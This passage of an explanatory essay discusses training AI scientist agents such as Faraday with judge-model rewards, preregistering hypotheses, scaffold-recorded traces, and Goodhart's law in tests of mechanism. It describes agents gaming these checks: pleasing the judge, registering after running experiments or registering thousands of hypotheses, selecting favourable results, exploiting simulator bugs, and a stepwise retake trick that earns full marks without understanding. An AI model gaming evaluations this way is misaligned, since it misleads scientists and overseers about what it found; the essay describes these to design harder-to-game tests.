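Developers usually train agents on tasks with a clear final score, which gives a model no reason to prefer a real experiment to a shortcut with the same result. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, rewarded the process as well. Their agent, Faraday, receives a paper with one figure blacked out and has an hour to reproduce the figure by running the experiment, usually on a smaller scale. A judge model then reads the code and the trace, compares the result with the original figure, and scores five things:

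- how closely the figures match
- whether the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the code implements the experiment that the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it followed instructions and didn't cheat

Faraday never sees the scoring rubric. The judge also estimates how much each step contributed, so training can reinforce the steps that helped.

Faraday is a fairly small model that hands the coding to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. After training on 242 machine-learning tasks, it scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex alone on 60% of 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to science. One of the training tasks was to test whether an agent could learn skills and reuse them. Claude gave the agent a ready-made library of skills, whereas Faraday had the agent learn them.

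Falck and colleagues picked such examples from the tasks on which Faraday's lead was largest. On average, Faraday only matched Claude on integrity and on implementing the paper's method. Its lead came from the depth of its experiments, reproducing claims and how closely its figures matched the paper's.

The same kind of judge supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce work that this judge scores highly. The judge's rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, with a rank correlation of 0.19. But the experts' correlation with one another was only 0.30, and Falck and colleagues had chosen tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed. In a second test, limited to cases the judge had rated strongly in Faraday's favour, people preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases.

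Training achieved something that instructions did not. Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite Codex's prompt 24 times in response to the judge's feedback, but Codex hardly improved, even though the final prompt named the specific failures. This fits the EurekaBench result, where telling Claude Fable 5.1 the goal helped much less than giving it the insight questions.

Replication also rewards an agent for supporting the paper's claim, so if the paper's explanation is wrong, a faithful copy will repeat the mistake. Bisht and colleagues propose using scientific simulators to train models instead. A simulator could score an explanation by changing part of the simulated system and checking whether the result matches the explanation's prediction, though a model might then learn the simulator's errors too. They also warn against any single fixed reward. If a system earns reward when simulation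 and experiment agree, it may discard a material that performs worse than the simulation predicted, whereas a scientist would want to know why the simulation was wrong.

### Registering hypotheses and publishing traces

An agent that tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. A reader who sees only the success can't correct for the other 19. Bisht and colleagues therefore want AI scientist systems to register every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before running any simulation or automated experiment. Researchers often resist preregistration because it takes time, but a system could do it with one automatic request. The repository would also preserve the failed hypotheses that journals leave out, and developers could use them for training.

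*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for studies with AI agents as participants. Researchers using it fix the exact model, settings and prompts in advance, disclose any pilot tests, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. Most of these items would suit an AI scientist system equally well.

Nobody has yet shown that preregistration improves the mechanisms such systems propose. An agent could also easily abuse it by running the experiment before registering, or by registering thousands of hypotheses and reporting only the one that succeeded. To prevent this, the repository itself would need to record the order of events and link each result to everything else the same system had registered. Even an honestly registered prediction may still explain nothing. For example, an agent could register in advance that a straight line will fit the enzyme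 data to within 3%, without proposing a mechanism.

Traces help people check whether a system did what it registered, just as they helped Luo and colleagues' judge model spot flawed projects. The scaffold has to record the trace, because an agent that writes its own trace can leave things out. Zitnik and colleagues propose that AI keep a running record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it, while scientists choose which experiments to run.

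### Whether each test becomes another score

Goodhart's law seems to apply to all of these remedies. If developers reward systems for passing a test of mechanism, the systems may learn to pass it without finding the mechanism.

A system can pass a test of mechanisms without understanding them if the test stays the same and the system can retake it. Suppose a test asks whether each of eight interventions will raise a result, lower it or leave it unchanged, and then reports which answers were right. An agent with no model of the mechanism can answer "raise" every time, then "lower" wherever that was wrong, then "unchanged" for the rest, and get full marks by its third attempt. Tests that grade an agent's written explanation have a similar weakness, because the agent can improve the wording without improving the explanation itself.

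The test is much harder to pass if the agent must submit its model before anyone chooses the interventions. An agent that guessed would get all eight right once in 6,561 attempts on average. If a thousand agents guessed, there would still be a 14% chance that at least one would score perfectly, but retesting that agent on eight new interventions would almost certainly show that it had been guessing.

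Most wrong models predict better than guessing because they get something right, as the straight line does with the direction of change. Whoever chooses the tests should therefore require predictions of amounts as well as directions, and look for conditions under which plausible rival models predict different results.

Physical experiments avoid a weakness of judge models and simulators. A judge model may rate an explanation highly because it is fluent, and an agent may exploit a bug in a simulator, but the rate of a chemical reaction doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. Instruments can still be faulty, and an agent that runs its own experiments can select the good results, so someone else should take the deciding measurements. These are slow and expensive, which limits how often a system can try again. That hinders training but makes the test harder to game.

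If the interventions are varied enough, optimising for them is no longer a problem, because the easiest way to keep passing is to have a model with the right structure. Murphy cites theoretical work by Richens and Everitt (2024) that connects reliable prediction across a wide range of interventions with having a causal model, but notes that a finite set of tests can't establish that a model is causal. The choice of interventions therefore matters more than their timing. If every test after submission used a substrate concentration between 1 and 5 and left the enzyme unchanged, the straight line would still pass.
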